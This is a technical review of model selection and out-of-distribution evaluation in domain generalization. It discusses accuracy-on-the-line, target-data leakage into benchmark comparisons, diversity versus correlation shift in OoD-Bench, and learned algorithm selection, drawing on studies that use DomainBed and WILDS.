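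| Dataset | Current weights | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| VLCS | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| OfficeHome | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| DomainNet | 0.84 | 1.00 |

With the current weights, source accuracy is a poor guide to which checkpoint is best on the target, except on DomainNet. Averaging the weights makes it a much better guide on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, but not on VLCS. On PACS, averaging lowers the correlation for photographs from 0.09 to −0.38, which the mean across domains does not show. The high correlation on DomainNet may only reflect unfinished training. If source and target accuracy both rise until the end of training, they rank the checkpoints identically, and choosing by source accuracy just selects the last one.

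A high correlation between source and target accuracy within a run does not help to choose between runs. When Arpit and colleagues trained several models on PACS and TerraIncognita with different seeds and settings, source accuracy poorly predicted which would do best on the target, with or without weight averaging. Hyperparameter selection requires comparing runs, so weight averaging can make early stopping safer while leaving the choice of learning rate or penalty weight almost as uncertain as before.

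### How target data leaks into a comparison

A study can follow DomainBed's procedure and still use data from the target domain, because researchers choose which settings the search covers. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a researcher could first find out which values work on the test domains, then run the standard procedure on only those values. The researcher's paper would report training-domain validation, even though the test domains had already guided much of the selection.

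To limit the possible benefit, they recommend testing each trained model on several target domains at once, since settings that happen to suit one target are less likely to suit three. They trained on half the domains of DomainNet or of NICO++, a set of photographs with varied backgrounds, and tested on the other half. The table shows by how many points oracle selection beat selection on source data when oracle selection was limited to one setting for one, two or three target domains.

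| Target domains | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photos, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

With three targets, the advantage falls by 35% to 79%. Even with one target, it never exceeds 1.3 points, far less than ERM gained from the oracle on Colored MNIST or TerraIncognita. But leads of one point are common in this field, so a leak of this size could change a ranking.

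Changing the search range can also be legitimate. DomainBed drew MMD's penalty weight from 0.1 to 10. Yu and colleagues lowered both limits by a factor of ten because the training loss would not fall otherwise, which they could see without target data. On DomainNet, MMD then scored 39.3%, the same as ERM, compared with 23.4% in DomainBed. Yu and colleagues also trained for three times as many steps and started from different pretrained weights, so the range may not explain the whole difference. In DomainBed, MMD reached only 23.5% even with oracle selection, which can choose only among the settings tried.

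Pretraining can also leak information about the target. ImageNet consists of labelled photographs, so a network pretrained on it has learned much about any target domain made of photographs. Yu and colleagues used ERM to train either the whole network or only the last layer, which leaves the ImageNet features unchanged. On OfficeHome, training only the last layer scored 67.9%, compared with 65.5% for training the whole network. On PACS, training only the last layer was slightly better for photographs (97.7% against 97.4%) and much worse for sketches (45.9% against 77.1%), which look least like ImageNet. The advantage of training only the last layer disappeared when the networks were pretrained without labels.

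Such knowledge is useful to someone building a product, whatever its source, but it is a problem for comparisons between algorithms, because a method can score well by preserving the pretrained features without learning anything general from the source domains. When Yu and colleagues reran ten algorithms with a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels, RSC rose from seventh place to second, and Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across domains, fell from third to eighth. ERM stayed sixth. The methods in fourth to ninth place were only 1.1 points apart, so chance may account for some of these changes in rank.

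### Newer criteria and the oracle gap

Several proposals select models using more than accuracy on the source data. In *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out that many methods train a model to lower both its classification error and the discrepancy between domains, but researchers then select by classification error alone. They prove that no model can minimize both at once, and they propose a validation score that counts both. The score relies on the same assumption as the training penalty. If the discrepancy term compares only the overall distribution of features, it would miss the colour rule in Colored MNIST, just as CORAL's penalty does.

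*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) sets up a direct test of such source-based measures. The benchmark uses each fixed measure to pick one run from a pool of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, without using any results on altered versions of the images. It then compares that run with the ones that turned out best and worst. A separate test uses labelled results from one family of alterations to decide which measure to trust on another, which is closer to using a WILDS validation set than to selecting from source data alone.

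The benchmark's target is the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images. A model with a small gap is not necessarily accurate, since a network that guesses at random has almost no gap. Even a measure that matched the oracle on this test might not find the most accurate model for a new domain.

Common practice has changed little. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, still relies mainly on training-domain validation and adds oracle selection. It acknowledges that training-domain validation may not predict accuracy on the target and that oracle selection leaks information. Yu and colleagues also kept training-domain validation for their new rankings, but called better model selection a fundamental research problem. None of these proposals establishes a general way to match oracle selection without target data.

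No criterion based only on source data can match an oracle, which selects models using target data, for every target. In Colored MNIST, classifying by colour works better on a target that resembles the two source domains, while classifying by shape works better on a target where the correlation between colour and label is reversed. The source data are identical in both cases, so a fixed criterion must choose the same model for both, whereas an oracle can choose a different model for each. A better criterion can still narrow the gap on the targets people expect to meet, but only by building in a correct assumption about those targets.

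## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new domains?

Training-domain validation works only if the models that do best on the source domains also do best on the target. This is roughly true for many shifts. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often fall close to a single upward-sloping line, whatever the architecture or training settings. On these shifts, improving accuracy on familiar data, as standard training aims to do, also improves accuracy on new data. But on some shifts the points don't fall near a line, and on others the line slopes downwards, so models that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be less accurate on new data.

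### How closely models follow the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including seven natural shifts, in which the images are unaltered but come from a new source. They used the 78 models trained without any special robustness technique to fit lines predicting accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the ordinary test set. R², the share of the variation in accuracy between models that the line accounts for, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, a second test set built by the same procedure as the original, and 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. The lowest R² among the four datasets collected separately from ImageNet was 0.83, for a set of video frames.

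*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this to distribution shifts from WILDS and to more than 3,000 models, ranging from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to transformers. The table shows some of the paper's fits.

| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New test set built in a similar way (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures with the same labels (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
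| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Rendered objects | Changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues also varied model size, regularization, training time and the amount of training data, from 1% to 80% of the full set. Each change moved models along the line without shifting it. On iWildCam, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, but on FMoW both followed the same line.

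### The probit scale and effective robustness

The relation is close to straight only after a change of scale. The probit of an accuracy is $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the ends, so the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. On this scale the line is

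$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + b$$

Taori and colleagues used the logit, a similar transformation.

For example, a hypothetical shift might have slope $a = 0.9$ and intercept $b = -0.5$. A model with 80% accuracy on familiar data has a probit of 0.84. The line maps this to 0.9 × 0.84 − 0.5 = 0.26, which corresponds to 60% accuracy on the new domain. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar data has a probit of 1.28, which the line maps to 0.65, or 74% accuracy on the new domain.

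Suppose a new training method takes a model from the first position to the second. Its accuracy on the new domain rises by 14 points, but a larger network or more training data could have produced the same rise by improving accuracy on familiar data. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, the accuracy on new data beyond what the line predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big)$$

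Here $\beta$ is the curve fitted to ordinary models, which in the example is $\beta(x) = \Phi(0.9\,\Phi^{-1}(x) - 0.5)$. The method that raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% on familiar data and from 60% to 74% on the new domain has an effective robustness of zero. A method that keeps accuracy at 80% on familiar data and reaches 65% on the new domain has an effective robustness of 5 percentage points.

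A method can have positive effective robustness and still be a poor choice. If a model trained with it scores 75% on familiar data and 58% on the new domain, where the line predicts 54%, its effective robustness is about 4 points. But if ordinary training would have given the same model 60% on the new domain, the method lowered its accuracy there by 2 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this change, which they call relative robustness.

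They found a case like this among models trained on images altered to cause mistakes. On a test that scores a model by its worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the training lowered the ResNet-50 versions' accuracy on this test by an average of 8.5 points. Across the natural shifts, most robustness techniques gave little or no effective robustness. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which the language-and-image model CLIP also uses.

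### Why a line might arise

Miller and colleagues derive a line in a simple model of two classes. The examples of each class scatter around a mean, $\mu$ for one and $-\mu$ for the other, with noise of size $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu / \sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$, so its probit is the distance from the class mean to the decision boundary, in units of noise. Now let the shift multiply the means by $r$ and the noise by $s$, and also move the means by a distance $m$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The new accuracy satisfies

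$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{r}{s}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + \frac{m}{s\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

With thousands of input dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero. Every linear classifier then lies close to a line with slope $r/s$, regardless of how it was trained.

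The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. If the shift changes the features that a classifier relies on most, the last term can be large and will differ between classifiers. The reversed domain of Colored MNIST is an extreme case, because colour is both the strongest cue in the source data and the one that changes.

The strength of the correlation also depends on the noise's covariance. When Miller and colleagues added equal, independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the R² between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the noisy ones was only 0.44. With noise that had the same covariance as the images, it rose to 0.93, as the theory predicts.

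### How the line would explain ERM's record

If every method falls on the same line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on a new domain, the methods rank the same on both. Another method could then beat ERM on a new domain only by being more accurate on the source domains, which few of these methods aim for. ERM minimizes the loss on familiar data directly, while adding a penalty interferes with that goal. This is consistent with DomainBed, where a larger network helped more than any change of algorithm, and with TableShift, where some robustness methods had smaller gaps between familiar and new data only because they did worse on familiar data.

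It is less certain that domain generalization methods fall on ERM's line. Taori and colleagues note that their findings resemble those of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, but the 204 models they tested included no domain generalization algorithms. Miller and colleagues state their main conjecture only for ERM. Testing the explanation would require plotting each method's accuracy on target data against its accuracy on source data, as Miller and colleagues recommend for all new techniques.

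Accuracy on familiar data also does not reliably predict small differences in accuracy on new domains, even when the two are tightly correlated. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ERM models stay within one percentage point of the curve relating the two on shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNetV2. A one-point lead, typical of this field, is therefore within the scatter.

R² depends on how much the models differ in accuracy, as well as on how closely they follow the line. Suppose accuracies on new data scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the predicted accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, as they might in a mix of old and new architectures, R² is 15² / (15² + 1²) = 0.996. If they come from tuned runs of a single network and have a standard deviation of half a point, R² is 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2. A line that fits thousands of models almost perfectly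 can therefore be a poor guide to choosing among 20 good ones. This may partly explain why Arpit and colleagues found source accuracy so unreliable for comparing their runs.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a shift does have a line, a developer who knew its slope and intercept could predict accuracy on the new domain. Fitting the line normally takes labelled data from that domain. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way round this, based on how often two networks give the same answer, which anyone can count without labels. Where accuracy follows a line, the agreement between pairs of networks tends to follow one with the same slope and intercept. The estimate takes three steps:

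1. Train several networks and measure how often each pair agrees on familiar data and on unlabelled data from the new domain.
2. Fit a line to these pairs on the probit scale. If they do not fall on a line, don't use the method.
3. Put a network's accuracy on labelled familiar data into the equation of that line.

In an invented example, one pair of networks agrees on 85% of familiar images and 67% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 95% and 84%. On a probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about −0.5. A network with 90% accuracy on familiar data should score about 74% on the new domain.

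*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a later theoretical analysis for a simple type of regression and a later test-time adaptation algorithm built on the same idea.

The estimate can be far off if the networks share a shortcut. In the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, two networks that rely on colour give the same answer to almost every image, and about 90% of those answers are wrong. Their agreement would hardly fall, so the method would predict accuracy near the 85% of the source domains instead of the true 10%. The check in step 2 might not reveal this, because pairs that agree equally often in both domains also lie on a line. The method is safest where accuracies in the two domains are already likely to lie on a line, such as on a new test set similar to earlier ones.

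### When the line disappears or reverses

On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found no useful linear relationship between accuracy at the known hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Models with 95% accuracy at the known hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. The spread remained large after they averaged each model over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it.

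Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at the same data. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each. They used ten new seeds per network and between one and ten passes through the training data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. When they plotted each network separately, nearly all the plots showed a downward trend across training times, meaning that classifiers with higher accuracy at the known hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one.

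The range of accuracies at the known hospitals was narrow, so Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers in sets of 24, with a penalty that pushed those in a set to use different features. Among these classifiers, higher accuracy at the known hospitals went with higher accuracy at the new one up to a point, and with lower accuracy beyond it. They also showed how earlier work could have missed the trend. When they put all ten networks in one plot and kept only the classifiers trained for the full ten passes, the points formed a vertical line, because these classifiers had similar accuracy at the known hospitals but very different accuracy at the new one.

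On four of five further datasets, the researchers found inverse relations, of varying strength, between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. On Waterbirds, the two accuracies peaked at different points in training, and there was a similar trade-off between methods. The researchers say this happens when a feature predicts the label in familiar data but is misleading in the new data. They prove for linear regression that, with a large enough shift, adding such a feature lowers the loss on familiar data and raises it on new data. They acknowledge that it is difficult to estimate how often this happens in practice.

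Teney and colleagues also conclude that a study that keeps only the models with the highest source accuracy cannot discover a method that improves accuracy on new domains but somewhat lowers source accuracy. This limitation applies to the DomainBed results under training-domain validation. It applies much less to the results under oracle selection, which ignored source accuracy but could not pick models from earlier in training. ERM was still close to the best method under oracle selection.

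Sanyal and colleagues identify another way that accuracy on new domains can fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. It can happen when some training labels are wrong, the model fits every label exactly, and the data contain many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. To memorize a wrong label, the model has to use something other than the real signal, such as nuisance features. Memorizing may reduce accuracy on familiar data only slightly, but it makes the model sensitive to changes in those features.

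They tested this on a version of the FMoW satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label, training more than 400 models:

| Training labels | Does the model fit every label? | Relation between familiar and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added errors | Yes | Positive |
| Errors added with probability 0.5 | Yes | Negative |
| Errors added with probability 0.5 | No | Positive, but weaker |

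On Colored MNIST, the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new domains also changed from positive to negative as the researchers increased the share of wrong labels. They conclude that on these datasets a spurious correlation did not reverse the relation without label errors. Wrong labels may not always be necessary, since Teney and colleagues found inverse relations without adding any.

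A theorem for linear classifiers shows why the number of nuisance features matters. Suppose a classifier uses $k$ of them, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. The shift moves each feature by an independent random amount with spread $\sigma$, and on average pushes against the weights with strength $\gamma$. If no example in the positive class has a score above $C$, and $C$ is at most $k\tau\gamma$, the shift turns a positive prediction into a negative one with probability at least

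$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

The pushes add up across features, while the random parts partly cancel. With $\tau = M = \sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $C = 2$, the guaranteed minimum rate of wrong predictions is 36% with 10 nuisance features and over 99% with 50.

More data can make this worse. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorize. In a simulation with a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues found that adding noisy data raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on shifted data. The last row of the table suggests that stopping training before the model fits every label partly helps.

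### Can benchmarks with a line test for spurious features?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many domain generalization benchmarks cannot test the methods they are meant for. If a benchmark's shift leaves spurious features useful, or changes them too little to do harm, a model that uses every correlation in the source data will do well on the target. A method that removes spurious features then gains nothing and may lose accuracy. The researchers derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that under these conditions, source and target accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation across models.

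Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. It could therefore miss patients who had not yet been treated. If test images from another hospital also show mostly treated patients, the tube remains a good cue, and a model that relies on it will score well on the benchmark.

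Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that, on most of them, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also had higher accuracy on new domains. They recommend that researchers choose benchmarks without this pattern and look for natural events that change correlations, such as a pandemic. The choice of source domains also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes adding a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. The worst domain's accuracy stayed far below the median when colour agreed with the label in the new domain, as in the ordinary ones, but was much closer to the median when the new domain reversed that correlation.

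The argument weakens the case for reading the benchmark results as proof that removing spurious features is useless. It has less effect on the practical advice. WILDS takes its shifts from real applications, so a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new domains there is some evidence that changes in spurious features did not dominate in those applications. A benchmark chosen because ERM fails on it can test whether a method works against spurious features, but not how often users will need that method.

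Misspecified benchmarks cannot fully explain why domain generalization methods rarely beat ERM. Colored MNIST and Camelyon17 do not show a positive linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new domains, yet these methods still failed to beat ERM on them in the main comparisons. On Colored MNIST, model selection was partly responsible.

A positive correlation across a whole test set can also hide a negative one within part of it. Suppose a model that does better on familiar data raises accuracy from 60% to 85% on half of the new images and lowers it from 60% to 50% on the other half. Overall accuracy still rises from 60% to 67.5%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, a gradient-based search for such subsets. On widely used benchmarks, it found subsets,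 sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on new data. Some of these correlations were as strong as −0.9.

A search for examples that better models get wrong will always find some by chance. Subsets found this way are more convincing if the pattern also holds for models not used in the search, or if the examples share some feature. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that their examples do share features. In chest X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the area around the heart.

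## Do new features and changed correlations call for different methods?

*OoD-Bench* separates two kinds of distribution shift. Diversity shift comes from features that appear in the training data or the test data but not both, such as pencil lines when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches. Correlation shift comes from features that appear in both but relate differently to the label, such as colour in Colored MNIST. These two shifts roughly match unseen attributes and spurious correlations in SubpopBench.

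*OoD-Bench* measured both kinds of shift, new features and changed correlations, in common datasets and compared 15 algorithms with standard training (ERM) on each. Most of the algorithms beat ERM on at most one kind. The paper suggests this may be why they have looked no better than ERM.

### Measuring the two shifts

Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the test distribution, and $z$ a value of the features that do not determine the label. $S$ contains the values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and $T$ those that occur in both. Then

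$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both shifts lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to feature values that are rare in either distribution. The definitions assume that each label is equally common in training and test, and the team reweights the data when it isn't. Neither shift therefore includes changes in label frequency, which accompanied large drops in accuracy in TableShift.

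In Colored MNIST, suppose colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training and 10% at test. Half the images are red and half green in both distributions, so no colour is new and diversity shift is 0. For each colour, the probability of its usual label falls from 0.85 to 0.10, and that of the other label rises from 0.15 to 0.90:

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\times 2\times\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}\times\big(|0.85-0.10|+|0.15-0.90|\big) = 0.75$$

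If a model is trained only on photographs and tested only on sketches, and the feature is style, neither style occurs in both distributions. Diversity shift is therefore (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, and correlation shift is 0. If 30% of the training images had been sketches, only photographs would be missing from one of the distributions, and diversity shift would be 0.70 / 2 = 0.35.

Real images come without a list of features, so the team estimates them:

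1. Take labelled samples of equal size from both distributions, and train a network to tell from an image and its label which sample it came from. The network has to find features whose relation to the label, or whose frequency, differs between the two.
2. Reduce each image to eight numbers inside this network, and estimate how densely each sample fills the space of those numbers.
3. Where one density is close to zero, add the difference to diversity shift. Elsewhere, compare the label probabilities and add the difference to correlation shift.

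The table gives the estimates, averaged over five runs, with error bars in brackets.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 (0.05) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 (0.02) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| TerraIncognita | 0.92 (0.06) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 (0.80) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| DomainNet | 0.43 (0.03) | 0.08 (0.00) |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.55 (0.13) |
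| CelebA | 0.02 (0.02) | 0.29 (0.04) |
| NICO | 0.11 (0.06) | 0.24 (0.08) |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 (0.01) | 0.21 (0.01) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.49 (0.10) |

### How far to trust the estimates

The individual numbers are unreliable, although the division into two groups looks clear. The estimate for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum of 1, with an error bar almost as large as the scale. On PACS, replacing ResNet-18 with another type of network gave values as high as 2.68. ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, has a diversity shift of only 0.06, while PACS, with a similar change of style, has 0.81.

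For three datasets, the estimates can be checked directly against the number of images in each group. In NICO, the labels are animal and vehicle, and the misleading feature is the setting. Only 4% of the training images taken on snow show animals, compared with 90% at test. Applying the formula to the setting gives a correlation shift of 0.86, more than three times the estimate. For gender in CelebA, it gives 0.44. NICO has the strongest correlation shift of the three by these counts, followed by Colored MNIST, but the weakest by the estimates.

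The choice of features explains some of the difference. If $z$ records the shape of the digit as well as its colour, the formula's value for Colored MNIST falls from 0.75 to 0.61, close to the estimate of 0.55. The high value for ImageNet-V2 may be partly noise, because Step 3 needs a separate density for every label and ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class.

The method also needs labelled examples from the test distribution. Someone who has those could use them to select a model or add them to the training set. The measure can help explain old benchmark results, but a developer cannot use it to predict which shift will occur in an unseen domain.

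### Rankings under each shift

The team tested all of DomainBed's alternatives to ERM except CDANN, and added three newer ones. They used ResNet-18 on every dataset but Colored MNIST and searched for hyperparameters as in DomainBed. An algorithm scores +1 on a dataset if its accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 if below it, and 0 if within it. The table shows ERM and seven of the 15 alternatives, starting with the datasets that have diversity shift.

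| Algorithm | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Camelyon17 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 0 |
| RSC | 82.8 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 94.9 | +2 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.9 | +2 |
| SagNet | 81.6 | 62.7 | 42.3 | 95.0 | +1 |
| CORAL | 81.6 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.2 | 0 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | −1 |
| VREx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | −1 |
| Group DRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | −1 |

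The same algorithms rank differently on the datasets with correlation shift:

| Algorithm | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 0 |
| RSC | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 | −1 |
| MMD | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | −1 |
| SagNet | 30.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 | −2 |
| CORAL | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 | −1 |
| IRM | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 0 |
| VREx | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | +1 |
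| Group DRO | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | +1 |

Only RSC, MMD and SagNet have a positive score under diversity shift, and only VREx and Group DRO have one under correlation shift. No algorithm has a positive score under both, but this would often happen by chance. Two independent random draws from the 15 algorithms, one of three and one of two, would have no algorithm in common 63% of the time.

The scores also exaggerate small differences. ERM's error bar on PACS rounds to 0.0, so SagNet's score rises by one for a lead of 0.1 percentage points. MMD has one of the two best scores under diversity shift, but its average accuracy on those datasets is about 0.9 percentage points below ERM's because it does badly on TerraIncognita. Only RSC has a higher average than ERM, by 0.5 percentage points.

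### Were the methods tested on the wrong shift?

On this explanation, researchers designed methods such as IRM for correlation shift but tested them mostly on diversity shift. DomainBed does test mostly diversity shift. *OoD-Bench* measured five of DomainBed's seven datasets and found that only Colored MNIST has mainly correlation shift. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) similarly argues that domain generalization benchmarks in general mainly measure changes in the inputs and hardly test changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

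On correlation shift, these methods beat ERM only on Colored MNIST, which suggests that the wrong tests are not the main reason for ERM's record. IRM and VREx beat ERM there by 30.3 and 26.4 points, but they remain well below the 75% that shape alone would give. MMD's 50.7% is no better than guessing, but it counts as a success because ERM relies on colour and scores below 50%. These results also used oracle selection, without which every algorithm in DomainBed failed on the reversed domain.

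The gains do not carry over to photographs. Of the 15 alternatives' 30 results on CelebA and NICO, one (RSC on NICO) is above ERM's error bar and 15 are below it. RSC is also the best algorithm under diversity shift.

This explanation also doesn't show why methods meant for new domains do not do better under diversity shift, where CORAL scores 0, DANN −2 and MLDG −4. Testing on the wrong shift can explain part of IRM's poor average in DomainBed, but not why methods across the field nearly tie.

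*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) proposes a method meant to handle both shifts and reports that it does so on the DomainBed datasets. Its main comparison also uses oracle selection, so it does not show that the method would succeed on Colored MNIST without target data.

### Reasons to expect different methods

One theoretical result supports matching the method to the shift. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) considers methods that require a model's features to be independent of an attribute, either overall or among examples with the same label. It proves that no single requirement of this type is valid for every kind of shift.

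In Colored MNIST, shape and colour are both correlated with the label, so they are correlated with each other. A rule requiring features to be independent of colour would therefore reject shape, which the model should use. A rule requiring independence within each label would accept shape, because shape and colour are independent among images with the same label. But if a gene and smoking independently cause a disease, patients without the gene are more likely to be smokers, since something else must have made them ill. The second rule would then reject the gene, even though it passes the first because it is independent of smoking in the whole population.

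The theorem rules out one fixed constraint for all shifts, but a single method could still help somewhat with most of them. The largest experiment on this question suggests that some do. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 models with 26 approaches and found that an approach that helps with one shift tends to help with others, even if it was designed for only one. Simple image augmentation did best overall.

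Jeon and colleagues' design separates the type of shift from the dataset better than *OoD-Bench* does. They took five datasets with several labelled attributes and resampled each to create spurious correlations, rare values, unseen values and combinations of these, which gave 33 cases per dataset. They also added three WILDS datasets. When a hard shift was combined with easier ones, the hard one largely determined the overall difficulty.

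The two studies conflict less than they seem, because they compare different things. The 26 approaches include five network architectures and six pretrained models used without further training. A stronger network will often be more accurate under every shift, and this alone makes results on different shifts correlated. Only two of the 26, IRM and CausIRL, are in the study's category of general methods for out-of-distribution data. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), which uses the same three basic shifts, found that augmentation and pretraining were often effective and that domain generalization algorithms were effective for certain datasets and shifts.

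The form of the model can matter as well as the training algorithm. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) created diversity shift in tabular data by holding out a connected region of the data for testing. They compared LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, with CoGA²M, a model that adds up smooth curves for single features and pairs of features. CoGA²M predicted better in the held-out region on 16 of the 22 datasets, and its performance fell significantly less than LightGBM's (p = 0.006).

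That result depends on which datasets are included. Dimitriadis and colleagues left out datasets on which both models did worse than predicting the average. On two of the excluded datasets, CoGA²M's R² was −111 and −232, while LightGBM's was about −5.5 on both. A smooth curve can extend sensibly into a gap in the data, but it can also produce very large errors there.

### Choosing an algorithm from the data

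If different shifts favour different algorithms, a program might learn to pick the right one. Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, resampled CelebA into 720 small tasks with different sizes and degrees of shift. They ran five algorithms on each task: ERM, Group DRO, oversampling of rare groups, undersampling of common ones, and logit adjustment, which enforces a wider margin for rare groups. They then trained a small network to predict, from six facts about a dataset, which algorithms would come within 5 points of the best. These facts included the dataset's size, the strength of the spurious correlation and how easily a model can detect the spurious feature.

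The table gives the error on the worst group, in percent. The selector was trained only on CelebA tasks, so the MetaShift rows show whether its rules transfer to other images. The best fixed algorithm is the one that turned out best across all the test tasks.

| Test tasks and pretrained network | ERM | Best fixed algorithm | Learned choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 57.8 | 49.8 | 47.7 | 44.9 |
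| CelebA, CLIP | 49.1 | 41.4 | 39.1 | 36.3 |
| MetaShift, ResNet-18 | 47.1 | 40.1 | 39.0 | 36.4 |
| MetaShift, CLIP | 35.6 | 28.0 | 27.2 | 24.5 |

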